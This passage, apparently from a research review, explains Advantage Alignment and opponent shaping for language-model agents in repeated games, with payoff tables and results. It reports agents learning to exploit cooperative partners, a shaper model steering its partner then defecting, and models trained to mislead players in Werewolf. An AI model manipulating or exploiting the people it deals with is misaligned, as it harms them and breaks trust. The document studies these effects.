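Advantage Alignment assumes that the partner also wants high returns and favours actions that it expects to pay well. Suppose the partner did something earlier that left the agent better off than usual. The agent would like the partner to do it more often, and the partner will if it earns more afterwards. So the agent should reinforce its own later actions that benefit the partner. The partner's advantage, $A^2_t$, measures that benefit. Adding this up over all earlier steps gives

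$$A^*_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\right)A^2_t,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\beta$ sets the strength of the new term. The sum in brackets is positive if the agent has been doing well and negative if it has been doing badly. In the first case the new term favours actions that help the partner, and in the second it favours actions that hurt it.

For example, suppose two untrained players in the Prisoner's Dilemma each cooperate at random half the time. They average 2.25 points per round, so a player's advantage is its points minus 2.25. In round 2, cooperating earns the agent 1.5 points on average and its partner 4, while defecting earns the agent 3 and its partner 0.5. The table shows the modified advantage of each move with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\beta=2$.

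| What happened in round 1 | Agent's points | Cooperate in round 2 | Defect in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 1.4 | −1.4 |
| Only the agent defected | 5 | 7.0 | −7.0 |
| Only the partner defected | 0 | −7.1 | 7.1 |
| Both defected | 1 | −4.3 | 4.3 |

In every row, the ordinary advantage is 0.75 for defecting and −0.75 for cooperating. The modified advantage favours cooperating after the partner has cooperated and defecting after it has defected, which is tit-for-tat. A partner facing tit-for-tat also earns more points for itself by cooperating. Over ten rounds, it earns 30 points if it always cooperates and 14 if it always defects. Duque and colleagues' small agents learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat.

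In this example, the agent still learns to defect after mutual cooperation if $\beta$, the strength of the new term, is below about 0.7. Piche and colleagues found that a very high $\beta$ also causes problems, because when its partner is doing badly, an agent can increase the new term by doing badly too. The product of two negative advantages is positive.

The new term resembles the weight on a partner's payoff in the weighted-sum version of SVO, except that an SVO weight is fixed, while this one changes with how well the agent itself is doing and can turn negative. It comes from the aim of raising the agent's own return, so it serves that aim and is not a separate motive.

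### Results against cooperative and greedy partners

With Advantage Alignment, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 2.96 points per round against itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation earns 3. Without the new term, it averaged 1.0. The table shows points per round in the other two games, with the first-named player's score first.

| Players | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
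|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Cooperator and greedy | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |

The cooperators in Split No-Comm follow a fixed rule, but those in Trust-and-Split are language models trained on the utilitarian reward, the sum of both players' points. Trust-and-Split therefore directly compares a prosocial reward to a selfish reward with a different learning method. The prosocial agents did better with one another, averaging 49.9 points, but much worse against greedy agents.

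This resistance to exploitation is the main argument for Advantage Alignment. Small agents with guilt or a utilitarian reward were easy to exploit, but Advantage Alignment agents lost very little to greedy partners. When Piche and colleagues trained a new selfish agent against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the selfish agent could not gain an advantage and learned to cooperate, unlike the agent trained against GPT-OSS-120B.

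Prompting was less effective. When Piche and colleagues told an untrained model to play tit-for-tat and explained what that meant in each game, it followed the strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not cooperate robustly in the two bargaining games.

The training was not very reliable. In Trust-and-Split, two of eight runs ended in greedy play, so the other six must have averaged about 46 points. All three attempts with a different model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down and produced malformed text. The agents also became greedy in Split No-Comm unless they practised against older versions of themselves.

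### Partners that cannot or do not respond

Advantage Alignment depends on repeated play. A one-shot game has no earlier steps, so the term the method adds is zero and the agent learns exactly as an ordinary selfish agent would.

It also gives an agent no reason to spare a partner that never retaliates. The Advantage Alignment agents earned more than the cooperators they played, by 31 points per round in Split No-Comm. A utilitarian agent would have no motive to exploit cooperators this way, since taking items that the partner values more lowers the two agents' combined payoff.

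Another form of opponent shaping led to far worse exploitation. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a Gemma model, the shaper, which updated its weights only after its partner had learned from several games, so it could learn how its own play changed the partner's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper ended up with 3.96 points per round and its partner with 0.10. The shaper first kept its partner cooperating, then gradually cooperated less. They reached mutual cooperation only when the researchers changed the shaper's reward so that it scored highest when both cooperated. In the Stag Hunt, they reached mutual cooperation without this change.

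Only one of the two Gemma models was a shaper. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when both players can exploit each other in this way. They trained small selfish agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma, half the time against another learner and half the time against randomly chosen fixed strategies. To do well against so many strategies, an agent had to work out during a game what kind of opponent it faced, and adapt. A partner could then exploit it by steering how it adapted. When two agents tried to exploit each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

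Agents that trained only against another learner, or that were told whom they faced, ended up defecting. The approach uses ordinary reinforcement learning and doesn't require access to the partner's rewards, which Advantage Alignment needs during training. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to produce an agent's updates, and needs information about the partner only at that stage. An agent that then learns with the finished network uses only its own experience and payoffs. Neither team tested its method on language models. Piche and colleagues' agents still became greedy when they practised against older versions of themselves without the new term, so any useful variety in partners probably has to come from elsewhere.

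Larger groups are a harder problem. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* gives a version of the formula for more than two players:

$$A^{*,i}_t = A^i_t + \beta\gamma\sum_{j\neq i}\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^i_k\right)A^j_t.$$

The sum in brackets is the same for every other player $j$. An agent that has done badly because one player free-rode therefore has as much reason to hurt the players who contributed as to hurt the free-rider. In Cleanup, for example, an agent that stopped cleaning in response to a free-rider would leave fewer apples for everyone.

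Duque and colleagues nevertheless got good results with small agents in Commons Harvest, where five copies of their agent shared the map with two agents trained to overharvest. On a scale where a random agent scores 0, their agents scored 1.63, and no other method, including several with prosocial rewards, scored above 0.94. Their agents kept some patches alive for longer. But the 1.63 comes from the best of ten training runs, and no one has repeated the test with language models.

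### When the reward is for winning or influence

A selfish reward doesn't always have a clear effect on social behaviour. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained models on games such as Werewolf and Avalon, in which players have secret roles and try to identify or mislead one another. When the reward depended only on whether the model's side won, training was unstable. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at 0.88 but ended at about 0.38. A win depends on many statements and votes by several players, so the result gives little information about which of the model's choices helped.

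More specific rewards worked better. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded a Qwen model for correctly guessing which side each Avalon player was on, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 78%. In One Night Werewolf, they rewarded models playing the werewolf's helper for getting the other players to vote against someone other than the werewolf. All five models improved, though some only slightly.

These team games show that similar training can teach a model to understand other players or to get an innocent player voted out, depending on the reward. They aren't social dilemmas, so they don't show whether a model would give up its own points to help a group. As with Jaques and colleagues' small agents, a reward for influence doesn't specify whether the influence should help anyone. Zhang and colleagues warn that rewarding persuasion alone could produce "effective but misaligned influence", and suggest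 also rewarding an accurate understanding of the situation and progress towards a worthwhile shared goal.

Designers can also add penalties to a selfish reward. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, subtract penalties for being exploitable, for colluding with a partner and for harming others. The penalty for harming others is closer to a prosocial motive than the penalty for being exploitable, which protects the agent. They found that a penalty has no effect if it is the same for every attempt in a group, because the training method compares those attempts, so the penalty cancels out. A designer who adds guilt or SVO to a language model's reward as a penalty would have to calculate it separately for each attempt.
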